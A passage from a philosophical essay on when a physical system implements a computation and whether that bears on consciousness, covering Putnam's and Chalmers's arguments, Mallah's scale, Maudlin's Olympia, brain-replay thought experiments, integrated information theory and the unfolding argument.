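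The rules must also hold for states that never occur, so each of the eight rows needs some physical state that would lead to the right successor. Putnam briefly answered a complaint of this kind by saying that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar various possible worlds are to ours, and that similarity is too vague to rely on. Chalmers replies that his requirement involves no comparison of worlds. It is like the law of gravity, which applies to any two bodies with mass, not just to a pair that happened to attract each other between 12:00 and 12:07. This seems right, but it treats things a machine never does as relevant, and Maudlin's puzzle about idle machinery calls that into question.

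An easier reply would be that "second or fourth state" is not a natural state. Chalmers does not use this reply, because whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states would support it.

Chalmers illustrates how demanding his conditions are with a system of 1,000 parts, each of which can take ten values. The system has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and each needs a rule specifying which state follows it. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys all the rules is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), a number with about 10¹⁰⁰³ digits. The corresponding figure for the three neurons is one in 8⁸, or about one in 17 million.

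These odds assume that the labels are chosen at random. Putnam chooses his labels to fit the computation, and an object as large as a wall has a vast number of microscopic states to choose from. The low odds of a random match therefore don't show that no match exists.

### A clock and a dial

In fact Chalmers himself repairs Putnam's argument so that it meets both requirements. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states without repeating, and a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever it is set. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on a rock the dial. For the three-neuron network, four dial settings are enough:

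| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 110 |
| 3 | 011 | 101 | 111 | 110 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The rows continue for as long as the clock runs. All eight states of the network now have physical counterparts, and all eight rules hold reliably. For instance, if the object were in 101, the clock would be at 2 and the dial at 2 or 3, and the next tick would take it to 111. Chalmers assumes that the clock never stops, because if it did, its last states would have no successors.

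He therefore concedes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that has no inputs and no internal parts. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, so the automaton is just a few chains of states that end in loops. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person does in a lifetime, but the person would have responded differently if the world had been different.

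Adding inputs helps less than one might hope. Chalmers shows that if an object has a dial and a memory that records every input, it implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour. For example, suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. With a dial and a memory, the first device implements the same automaton as the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type. If minds depended on such automata, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, provided each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

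### Separate parts

Like the eight-position dial described earlier, this object has no separate part for neuron B. You have to read both the clock and the dial to find the value of A, B or C. Chalmers therefore excludes this case by moving to combinatorial-state automata, in which each component needs its own physical region.

Chalmers admits that his definition still counts some false implementations as genuine. Suppose a system has three regions, and at every step each region stores a complete copy of what was in all three, together with the latest input. Each region then holds enough information for an observer to give it whatever value the automaton requires. Such a system triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger, and an imitation of a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated time. No real object is like this,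 but Chalmers thinks his definition should still exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, or some condition of causal relevance, and leaves the details to others.

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives simple physical examples of false implementations. One uses a weighing scale and a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the last and each with its own place on the pan. The total shows which weights are present, so an observer can label some pointer positions "prime" and the rest "not prime" and claim that the scale tests numbers for primality.

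The trick works on the three-neuron network too. A 4-gram weight stands for A, a 2-gram weight for B and a 1-gram weight for C, and each weight is on the pan when its neuron is firing. Three pointers, attached to the scale in different places, all show the total weight. The first stands for A's next value and counts as 0 at readings of 0 and 4, and as 1 otherwise. The second stands for B's next value and counts as 1 only at 5 and 7. The third stands for C's next value and counts as 1 only from 2 to 5. The pointers match the table whichever weights are on the pan, and every component has its own region. But the scale only adds weights, and the AND, OR and XOR come from how its readings are labelled.

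Mallah proposes two rules to prevent the labels from doing the computing:

1. The physical state behind a component's present value must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, except as far as the value itself reveals them.
2. The physical state behind one component must not reveal the present values of the others.

The scale violates both conditions. If B's next value is 0, you can infer only that A and C were not both firing. But in one such case the second pointer reads 6, from which you can infer that A was firing and C was not. You can also work out from any one pointer what the other two stand for. In the 46-step tape machine, by contrast, square 2 contains only a 0 or a 1 at the start of each cycle.

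| Requirement | Labelled rock | Clock and dial | Scale, for one update | Tape machine, read once per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit the actual run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every rule holds reliably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each neuron has its own region | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mallah's two rules | No | No | No | Yes |

### Are the restrictions principled?

Each row of the table excludes a case that the row above allows, so one might suspect that philosophers are adding conditions just to exclude rocks and scales. The requirement of reliable rules seems to have a better justification, since it follows from what it means to obey a rule. The requirement of separate regions is more open to suspicion, because space has no obvious connection with computation, and the requirement causes trouble for virtual memory while failing to exclude the scale. Mallah adds that in quantum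 physics the positions of a computer's parts might overlap without affecting what it computes.

Mallah's own rules are better justified, because we should not credit a machine with processing that is done in choosing the labels. But the rules need exceptions. Taken literally, they would exclude a pointer whose trembling varied very slightly with its history, even if the labels ignored the trembling, and a real neuron's spike probably carries similar traces of its history. Mallah therefore allows readings to be grouped into unbroken ranges before the rules are applied. The scale is still excluded, because its reading of 6 lies alone between 5 and 7. Another exception lets a row of memory cells count as a two-dimensional grid if the program uses it as one. For this exception, Mallah says that we must also check that trivial systems don't count as performing complicated computations, which suggests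 that the rules are still chosen partly to exclude unwanted cases.

The scale also fails Kanai and Ma's requirement that the states be the system's own, since nothing on it behaves differently when the second pointer is at "5 or 7" rather than somewhere else. If a builder added a switch that closed at exactly those two readings, the group would be a real division in the machine, but the switch would also act as an AND gate. The builder can make the scale pass the test only by adding the missing computation. That is a good sign that the test tracks something real, though Kanai and Ma's problem of saying which interventions and readings count remains unsolved.

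Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, doubts that anyone can conclusively exclude every deviant implementation, and appeals instead to how a system is used. A device works as an adding machine only if its user can detect the differences between its states. Even if some microscopic states of a rock happened to mirror addition, people couldn't use the rock as a calculator, though God could. Inside a brain, the users are other neural processes, which respond to fairly large changes and not to quantum ones. Egan's account works well for its intended purpose, which is to describe how cognitive scientists explain abilities such as seeing edges. It is less clear how to apply it to experience, because it is less clear what the user of a whole brain would be. If the user had to be someone outside the brain, what the brain felt would depend on who was using it.

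One could also decline to define what it is for a physical system to run a computation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats this as a basic concept that, like cause or person, we can clarify without reducing it to others. We don't need a definition to know that a rock isn't a calculator, but people who disagree about whether a simulated brain on a serial computer realises the brain's organisation will want a standard to appeal to.

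Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, with conditions on the causal relations among states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He thought this would not help, because a physical state would still be computational only relative to somebody's assignment. He says the same about an opponent who drops symbols and speaks only of discrete states and the transitions between them. But here he mostly repeats his claim, and functionalists can answer him as they can answer Lerchner, by saying that a machine's parts affect one another however anyone labels them. If Searle means that the 0s and 1s have no meaning until somebody gives them one, functionalists can agree, because their case doesn't depend on what the symbols mean.

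### Many computations, many experiences?

Even on the strictest of these accounts, one object implements many computations. Chalmers says there is no such thing as "the" computation an object performs. Everything implements a one-state automaton, and the computer on his desk ran a text editor and a clock program at the same time. The three-neuron network also implements a two-state automaton, because it stays silent if all its neurons are silent, and if any neuron is firing, at least one will be firing at every later step.

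Simple extra computations like these are harmless, since nobody thinks a two-state automaton is enough for a mind. The problem is more serious if the same parts can carry out two complicated computations at once. For example, a gate might have two inputs and one output, each with a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only a high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If a medium voltage also counts as 1, it computes OR. Both descriptions hold for all nine pairs of inputs, and both assign 0 and 1 to unbroken ranges of voltage. A circuit made of such gates would compute two different functions with the same physical changes.

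*Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012) argues that, under Chalmers's theory, the laws of nature allow a single physical system to have more than one entire mind. The paper draws three unwelcome consequences from this: it creates problems about knowledge, threatens the assumption that the mental depends on the physical, and casts doubt on whether computation can be the foundation for a science of the mind.

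Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter can have more than one mind, and suggests ascribing minds to a system together with a computation. A future computer running two sophisticated AI programs, for example, would have two minds. This gives him an answer to the threat about dependence, because the physical facts could still determine how many minds there are and what each is like. The problem about knowledge is harder, because if your neurons also supported somebody else's experiences under a different grouping, neither of you could find out.

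Near-duplicates are also a danger. Your brain without one of its neurons implements a slightly different automaton, which takes that neuron's signals as inputs. If every such automaton had its own experience, one headache would be billions of headaches. Integrated information theory avoids this with its exclusion rule, which Kanai and Ma do not accept.

Chalmers discusses a principle that would reduce the number in another way: if a system implements two automata that are each sufficient for its behaviour, and one implements the other, only the simpler one matters to the mind. This principle is too strong when applied to automata without internal parts, because the simplest automaton is then much like Kanai and Ma's canonical structure, and a brain and a matching lookup table would have the same mind. To avoid that result, a functionalist has to give up either the principle or the idea that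 automata without parts can describe a mind.

### When the decoding is as complicated as the computation

With N weights on Mallah's scale, the list of labels needs 2ᴺ entries, and someone has to test which numbers are prime before labelling them "prime". The tape machine's decoding has three entries, one for each neuron's square, and they stay the same however long the machine runs. It seems reasonable to reject a decoding that someone can write only by working out the computation's results. This rule excludes the rock, as well as the clock and dial, whose table required running the network from four starting points.

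The complexity of a decoding is, by itself, a worse test. Any limit on length would be arbitrary, and it would be odd if one more entry in the decoding could determine whether a system has a headache or feels nothing. A decoding can also be very complicated without containing the computation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a computer simulated a brain this way, its memory would look like noise to anyone without the secret key, but an experimenter with the key could read the state of every neuron. If she replaced one neuron's encrypted value with another, the other neurons would respond correctly. The key can be chosen without knowing anything about what the brain will do, so the machine must be doing the computing.

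A functionalist therefore has good reason to count the encrypted simulation. Mallah's first rule might exclude it, because an encrypted number can carry traces of the numbers it came from, and Kanai and Ma would have to decide whether "all the encryptions of 1" is a division that belongs to the machine. Destroying the key should not change the answer, because every cause and effect in the computer would stay the same even though no one could read the simulated brain's states.

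## Whether unused capacities and replayed activity make a difference

A rock with labels on its successive states does not implement a network of neurons, because the network would have responded correctly in states it never entered, and the rock would not. This seems a good way to distinguish a computation from a coincidence. But a headache happens at a particular time, and it is hard to see how it could depend on what the brain would have done then in other circumstances.

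### A neuron that never fires

The three-neuron network shows the difficulty on a small scale. If it starts in 100, it alternates between 100 and 001, and B never fires. If B's firing mechanism breaks, B stays at 0 whatever A and C do, but the network still alternates between 100 and 001. A recording of all three neurons would look the same as before.

The damage shows only when something disturbs the run. If an experimenter makes C fire while the network is in state 100, the network enters 101. The healthy network then goes to 111, 110 and back to 100, while the damaged one stays in 101 permanently. Because B is stuck at 0, the damaged network is in effect a simpler one in which A and C copy each other.

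The broken neuron makes no difference to experience if experience depends only on present activity, but it may make a difference if experience depends on the pattern of dependence, which has changed. A functionalist could expect the effect to be small, since only one of the damaged network's four possible states is now followed by a different state. She would still have to accept a difference in experience without any difference in what happens.

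### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this difficulty into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape produces a toothache. Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running that program, and builds the laziest one he can:

1. Start with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
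2. Note which trough Klara visits at each step of the run and what it does there, then put the troughs in the order of the visits. If Klara visits a trough twice, place a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels once along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara filled, and the arm knocks open the drains of those that Klara emptied. It makes the right changes in the right order, but it would make the same ones if the troughs had held something else.
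4. Put a float in each trough, at the height the water should have when the arm arrives. Chain each float to its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood between the gears holds in the state Klara was in at that step. If the water is at the wrong height, the float moves and pulls out the block. The arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over.

Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia. On the original tape, no float moves and the copies of Klara stay still. On any other tape, the arm works until the tape first differs from the original, and then one of the copies takes over. Olympia therefore responds to every tape as Klara would, so by the usual definition it runs the program.

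The arm by itself does not run the program, because it does not respond to the tape. A computational theory therefore implies that the arm has a toothache when the copies of Klara are attached but not when they are missing. Yet on the original tape, the same physical events happen in both cases. Maudlin thinks that an experience depends on what is physically happening while it lasts, and that inactive machinery cannot create or remove a pain. If he is right, the toothache cannot depend on the computation.

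The argument also works with the copies left in place. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching the gears. Each copy would then jam if a float released it, so Olympia would no longer run the program and the toothache should stop. Or the chains could slowly rust until they were too weak to pull out the blocks. The toothache should stop at that moment, although nothing else in the machine would have changed.

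Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the objection that any change in what a machine would do in other circumstances is also a change in what it is physically doing. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never reaches, the ball follows the same path, and the physical explanation of that path is the same. The table would now respond differently to other shots, but this shot is the same physical process.

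Maudlin then applies the argument to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions, and the recordings match exactly. Between the recordings, a synapse that played no part in the activity has broken. According to Maudlin, computationalists must allow that the person was conscious the first time but perhaps not the second. This overstates what they have to accept, because a slightly different computation might come with a slightly different experience. It would still be strange if losing an unused synapse changed the experience even slightly, and this reply doesn't work for Olympia, where the pieces of metal remove almost all the unused responses at once.

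Maudlin argues against the view that a program alone is enough for consciousness. His argument allows that a nonliving brain, made of silicon or water pipes, might be conscious as long as its parts drive one another as neurons do.

### Replies to Olympia

The simplest reply is to drop the requirement for unused responses. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. If experience depends only on the steps a machine takes, a broken B makes no difference. But that requirement excluded the rock, so anyone who drops it needs another way to say which sequences of steps are computations.

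Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia is not computing, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of the machine's activity. On the original tape, the water only leaves the floats where they already are. The same condition can be applied to the broken neuron, B. In the healthy network, B stays at 0 because A and C never fire together, while in the damaged network it does so because it is broken. A theory that takes causal history into account can therefore treat the networks differently even when their recordings match.

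But a neuron's failure to fire is an odd sort of active cause. If it counts, then water that holds a float in place seems to count too, and Olympia meets the condition. Real neurons partly avoid this problem. A signal from A alone would raise B's voltage without making it fire, so a silent neuron may be responding to its inputs all the time. A finer recording would show a difference in activity if the damage stopped that response, but not if it affected only B's ability to fire.

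Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that consciousness depends on activity and revises the account of computation by defining implementation through dispositions, such as a neuron's tendency to fire when it receives enough input. A computation's activity then depends entirely on changes in the properties of the material that carries it out, so no additional structure is needed. On this account, Olympia's arm seems to lack the required dispositions, and chaining idle machines to it does not supply them.

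Klein's approach gives an attractive answer when the broken neuron is B, but Maudlin's question comes up again, within a single cell, if the damage is in A. In the alternating run, only A and C change, and damage to B does not affect their dispositions. A would still fire if B did. The active parts are the same in both networks, so the experience should be the same too. Now suppose the damage is to the receptors on A through which B would excite it. Since B never fires, the run again stays the same, but an active neuron has lost a disposition it was not using.

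Kanai and Ma require the parts that carry a capacity to be active in producing the present state. Their two-register machine qualifies because it reads and rewrites its y register at every step. They describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's design the arm moves and the copies of Klara are idle, so the requirement has to be applied to the copies. It then excludes them, so Olympia implements the program but lacks the organisation that matters to experience.

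The broken neuron is a harder case for them. B never fires, but its silence affects the other neurons. From state 100, for example, C fires next because A is firing and B is not. If this effect is enough to count a silent neuron as active, the healthy B and the broken B are equally active, because they are silent at the same moments with the same effects. They differ only in how they would respond if A and C fired together. Under Kanai and Ma's definition, the two networks have different organisations because of this unused response, but requiring activity does not explain why the difference should affect experience.

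If silence does not count as activity, experience could depend on how a programmer saves computing time. The 46-step tape machine reads and rewrites the square for every neuron in every cycle, even when the value stays at 0. Some simulation programs save time by not updating a neuron until a signal reaches it. A neuron that received no signals would be active in the tape machine and idle in such a program, even though both went through the same simulated states.

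*Olympia and Other O-Machines* offers a further reply, that Olympia does compute, but with a different architecture from Klara's, and so is no threat to theories that require a Turing machine's architecture. The paper bases this on a classification of machines by the basic operations an experimenter could intervene on. It groups machines that reproduce a fixed series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which can get some answers from an "oracle" instead of working them out. The reply suits someone who thinks the method of computing matters, but it is less useful to someone who thinks a brain and a tape machine can share an experience, since those two also differ in architecture.

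### Replaying a brain's activity

Olympia keeps the responses and removes most of the activity, while the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) do the reverse in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* They update a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, using exaggerated versions of real laboratory techniques. They start from the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes experience, and after each step they ask the reader whether to keep that hypothesis.

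A volunteer looks at a green light and presses a button to report that she sees it, while equipment records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then carry out three steps:

1. Electrodes force every neuron through the voltages it had during the recording and override its natural inputs. The volunteer presses the button again, because the electrodes also drive her motor neurons.
2. The experimenters block every synapse in her brain, so that no neuron can influence another. The electrodes keep all the neurons firing on schedule.
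3. A surgeon cuts out the visual cortex and keeps it alive. The electrodes replay the recording in both pieces, first with the cortex in its old place and then with it somewhere else.

After the third step, the cutting could continue until single neurons lay far apart, all still firing at the right times. Each answer about when the experience of green disappears has an unwelcome consequence.

| When experience stops | What it must depend on | A theory that fits |
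|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Neurons causing one another to fire | Integrated information theory |
| Step 2 | Processes at the synapses, even when they do not affect firing | None of those Gidon and colleagues discuss |
| Step 3 | The brain's physical shape | Electromagnetic field theories |
| Never | Firing alone | Crick and Koch's early theory of neural correlates |

Gidon and colleagues think that many neuroscientific theories belong in the last row unless their supporters add an assumption. Their own proposal links consciousness to signals passing between the branches of certain cortical cells, and they count it among the theories that give no clear answer. Replay at the cell body bypasses those branches, and the proposal does not specify whether this matters.

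They also say that functionalist theories do not necessarily conflict with experience during the replay, because the replay reproduces the brain's patterns of activity, including those of a global workspace. This seems too generous, because during the replay no process uses what another broadcasts. Maudlin gives the functionalist's answer in a note on Zuboff's story. Normally, when one neuron sets off another, the second would have stayed silent if the first had. This is no longer true once a recording drives both, so the brain has stopped running its program. A functionalist who cares about the pattern of dependence can therefore say that the volunteer's experience ends at the first step, without having to consider scattered neurons.

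Replay poses a harder problem for anyone who compares consciousness to digestion. If electrodes forced every muscle cell in a heart through a recorded beat, the heart would still pump blood, and a stomach treated the same way would still digest food. Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should be different. A follower of Searle might accept that experience survives the first step, as long as the replay preserves whichever biological powers produce it. Anyone who denies that it survives has to explain how experience differs from pumping blood.

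Whether replayed brain activity preserves experience would matter for animal research and visual implants. If it does, an animal would suffer again every time researchers replayed a recording of its pain; otherwise, the animal might show every sign of agony while feeling nothing. Blind people already see flashes and even colours when implants stimulate their visual cortex. If experience requires neurons to influence one another, using more electrodes to control more of the cortex may eventually make a patient's vision worse.

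### A replay that changes nothing

A defender of present causes can reject both Olympia and the 2022 replay, because in both, something other than the original chain of causes produces the activity. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a case where that chain stays intact. They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switched on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on at most one node, and only one neuron fired.

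Gidon and colleagues recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only to correct a difference. When they showed the system red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the clamp had nothing to correct and injected no current, so the neurons drove one another just as they had without it. Yet with the clamp in place, the system could not respond in any other way. They call such a device a counterfactual eraser.

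In a living brain the eraser would have to act, because noise makes every run slightly different. In a deterministic computer simulation it could run without ever having to act. A programmer would add an instruction that compares each new state with a stored log and overwrites the state if the two differ. If the input is the same as before, the two will never differ. A functionalist who thinks that every unused response matters must say that this instruction can change or abolish the simulated person's experience without ever altering a value.

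The replies to Olympia also differ on the eraser case. The case meets Barnes's condition because the green light actively causes everything that follows. Klein could say that the neurons keep their own dispositions and that an outside device is merely set up to override them. For Kanai and Ma, the answer depends on whether the eraser is part of the system. If it is, the organisation has changed, but if it isn't, the neurons have the same organisation as before.

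Gidon and colleagues argue that the eraser should be counted as part of the system. They describe a Turing machine with a device that checks each symbol the head writes and each move it makes, and corrects any departure from a recorded run. The machine then goes through the same sequence of writes and moves whatever is on the tape, so its effective rule table is different. By contrast, they say, glasses that turn everything green also prevent the brain from responding to red, but don't change its rules.

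This shows that the machine and the eraser together follow different rules from the machine alone, but not that the larger system is the one whose experience is in question. Gidon and colleagues mention a similar device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device would force a man named Jones to commit an act if he changed his mind, but he commits it without the device intervening, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. It is natural to say that Jones also had his usual experiences as he acted. That verdict favours views on which the capacities that matter belong to the neurons at work, over views on which consciousness requires every response that the whole arrangement could give.

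### Silent neurons and disabled neurons

Integrated information theory contradicts Maudlin's starting point because it holds that silent neurons contribute to experience if they could fire. Marshall and colleagues predict that disabled neurons, which could not fire, do not contribute. Theories based on activity imply that experience is the same whether the neurons are silent or disabled, as long as the rest of the brain fires the same way.

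The healthy B and the broken B are examples of the two kinds. A healthy B that is silent but could have fired helps to distinguish the network's present state from its alternatives. A broken B cannot fire, and nothing that A or C does can affect it, so the three neurons together have a φs of zero. At most, A and C could still form a complex. On this theory, then, breaking a neuron that was not going to fire can change what has the experience, and so can an eraser that never acts. The theory's supporters accept this because they think experience depends on what a system is, not on what it is doing.

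Marshall and colleagues report no experiment that tests the prediction about silent neurons. They mention Intrepid, a recent collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments in advance, but give no result from it on this point.

A clean test would be difficult. Suppose researchers disable some silent neurons in a volunteer's brain and all other activity stays the same. Her speech and button presses depend on neurons that fire, so she will give the same report whether or not her experience has changed. If her report does change, then activity has changed somewhere, and a theory based on activity can try to explain the result too. The experiment could still favour integrated information theory if disabling silent neurons altered reports in a way that the theory had predicted and its rivals had not.

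### Running, replaying and storing a simulation

A simulated brain that runs once does only a small part of what its program could do. A programmer who knew every input in advance could delete each branch that this run will not reach, and the processor would carry out the remaining instructions as before. The simulated person would then have lost unused capacities, like the network with a broken B. The programmer could also replace the calculations, one at a time, with their known results, until the program only copied states from a log into memory.

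Deleting a simulation's unused branches preserves the causal link between each state and the next, while replacing its calculations with recorded results removes it. Rerunning the original program from the same starting point differs from replaying a log because the computer calculates every state again.

The table shows what follows for a functionalist, assuming that the simulation otherwise has everything experience needs.

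| Experience requires | Run once | Run once with an idle eraser | Replayed from a log | Only stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right sequence of activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right activity, with the parts driving one another | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Every response the program specifies | Yes | No | No | No |

The view in the middle row seems the most defensible. The first row implies that playing a sufficiently detailed recording produces a conscious subject, and the last implies that pain can depend on an instruction that never does anything. But defenders of the middle view still have to explain which unused dispositions belong to the active parts, as the example of the damaged receptors on neuron A showed.

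According to integrated information theory, it hardly matters whether an ordinary computer is calculating a brain's next state, copying it from a log or waiting, because its circuits have much the same structure in each case. On hardware with the structure it requires for consciousness, the theory implies that forcing the circuits through a recording would remove the experience, while leaving them inactive but able to respond might not.

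A file on a disk has no experience according to any row of the table, though it may belong to a paused simulation. Maudlin considers a machine that takes one step every thousand years and lies in scattered pieces for the other 999. He finds it odd that such a machine could have a toothache, but sees no way to turn this into an objection. If he is right, someone could save a simulated brain halfway through a toothache and load it a century later without the simulated person noticing a gap.

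## What evidence could show which level of description matters

An accurate simulation of a human brain would say that it was conscious. If it reproduces the pattern of dependence that leads from a headache to a complaint about a headache, it will complain, and if someone asks whether the pain is real, it will answer as the original person would. Functionalists expect these answers. So do supporters of integrated information theory, and so do people who think that only living things have experiences. An observation E supports one hypothesis, H₁, over another, H₂, only if the likelihood ratio

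P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

is greater than 1. If H₁ is that the simulation has experiences and H₂ is that it has none, both give its testimony a probability close to 1, so the testimony leaves us where we started.

Developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could explain whatever a model writes about its feelings, as Chandaria and colleagues point out. A brain simulation's complaints of pain seem to be better evidence, because a copy of the process that makes people complain would produce them. But they couldn't show whether that process needs living cells to be felt, because the simulation would produce the same words either way.

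A simulation that failed to match the brain would be more informative than one that matched it. If engineers built a simulation from ordinary physics and it kept diverging from the brain however much detail they added, that would support the view that experience changes what neurons do in ways that physics leaves out. This is how Kleiner and Ludwig understand dynamical relevance. Most of the views in dispute do not predict such a failure.

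### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use the same difficulty to object to causal structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. These include integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed. Lamme holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In experiments, early visual areas showed extra activity after about a tenth of a second when subjects saw a figure, but not when a second image masked it or when the subjects were under anaesthesia.

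The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the outset that an internal measurement indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which internal processes matter.
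5. So a causal structure theory is false if the unfolded network is conscious too, and untestable if its supporters insist that it is not.

The second premise relies on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input–output function arbitrarily closely. Doerig and colleagues count electrode stimulation of the brain as one more input, so it does not defeat the argument. They grant that an unfolded network often needs many more neurons, and they think this explains why brains have loops, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy. Awake brains may therefore be highly integrated because integration is efficient, not because experience consists of integration.

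They illustrate the argument with a hearing implant. A surgeon replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a device that has no loops but responds to incoming spikes with the same outgoing spikes as the tissue it replaced. She still says that she enjoys the sound of rain, and she does as well as before on every hearing test. A causal structure theorist must either accept that she hears as she did before or claim a loss of experience that no test could reveal.

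A designer can also add integrated information without changing behaviour. Suppose a network without loops computes a function F in two stages, f and then h. The designer inserts a highly integrated device that performs some reversible operation g, followed by a circuit without loops that undoes it. The whole network still computes the same function, because

h(g⁻¹(g(f(x)))) = h(f(x)) = F(x),

but it now contains as much integrated information as the device does. With the right device, the network would, according to the theory, be smelling ham while it reported seeing a cat.

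### Why the argument also threatens functionalists

Doerig and colleagues think the unfolding argument does not count against functionalist theories. Global workspace theory, for example, requires a network to broadcast information. A network without loops can do this by copying the contents of its workspace from each layer to the next, so that other processes can read them at any step. Unfolding preserves the broadcasting, so the theory implies that the original and unfolded networks are either both conscious or both not.

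This works for unfolding but not for every replacement that preserves behaviour. A lookup table could give the same outputs without broadcasting anything, so if a workspace theorist says that the table has no experience, no input–output experiment can check that claim either.

Functionalists who care about fine detail have the same problem with the unfolded network. Chalmers's principle leaves open what happens when two systems differ in organisation. But anyone who adds that experience requires the brain's organisation, down to the level of neurons, has to distinguish between systems that behave alike. Functionalists can avoid the argument only if they think that complete input–output behaviour determines whether a system is conscious, and they then have to treat a brain and a lookup table with the same behaviour the same way.

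Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, prove a general version of the result. In a typical experiment, researchers apply a theory to data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan, to predict an experience. They separately infer an experience from what the person says or does. A mismatch counts against the theory. The two kinds of data are independent if someone could change the internal workings without changing the reports. In that case, for every report there is a possible system that gives it and for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is mistaken. One of their examples of such a system is a Turing machine that emulates a brain's responses.

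Tying a theory's predictions completely to the reports is no better. If the information that determines the report also determines the predicted experience, no experiment could reveal a mismatch between the two, so the theory becomes untestable. Kleiner and Hoel put behaviourism in this group and, more tentatively, global workspace theory.

Kleiner and Hoel contrast consciousness research with the study of temperature. A physicist can predict a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules, then check the prediction with a thermometer. They say that the thermometer gives separate access to temperature, whereas in consciousness research the same physical system determines both the scan and the report. A physicalist may doubt that the cases are so different, because a thermometer also responds only to molecules. But physicists agree about which instruments count as thermometers, and there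 is no such agreement about how to measure experience.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of integrated information theory answer that researchers should first assess it by how well it explains the one case each of us is sure of, our own experience and our own brain. According to *Only what exists can cause*, if the theory explains that case well, researchers can extend it to systems whose reports they have no reason to trust. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, three of the four researchers who proposed the unfolding argument, have since maintained that first-person experience cannot rescue such theories. Kleiner and Hoel add that a theory could avoid experimental tests only if it followed uniquely from the character of experience. The repeated revisions of φs suggest that Tononi's axioms do not lead to a single formula.

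Researchers could also restrict the tests to humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make animal behaviour irrelevant. If a theory implied that an octopus felt no pain, researchers would have to accept this however the octopus behaved. This objection seems too strong, because researchers can give behaviour more weight the more an animal resembles us in other ways. Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that even in human brains an experimenter might be able to change the internal activity that a theory ties to consciousness, for instance with magnetic pulses, without changing the person's reports.

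The charge that causal structure theories are "false or untestable" is still overstated. Physicists accept claims about the inside of a black hole, which nobody outside can observe, because the theory behind them has succeeded elsewhere. Kleiner and Hoel themselves say that inaccessible predictions are not unusual in science. A theory that explained human experience much better than its rivals could reasonably guide our judgement about an unfolded network. But evidence from human brains may not favour a causal structure theory over a rival that assigns the same loops a function.

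Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, built the pair of tollbooth circuits that Ganesh later discussed. The barrier lifts after eight quarters, so each circuit uses three bits of memory to step through eight states. The circuits differ only in which pattern of bits represents which state.

| Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
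|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

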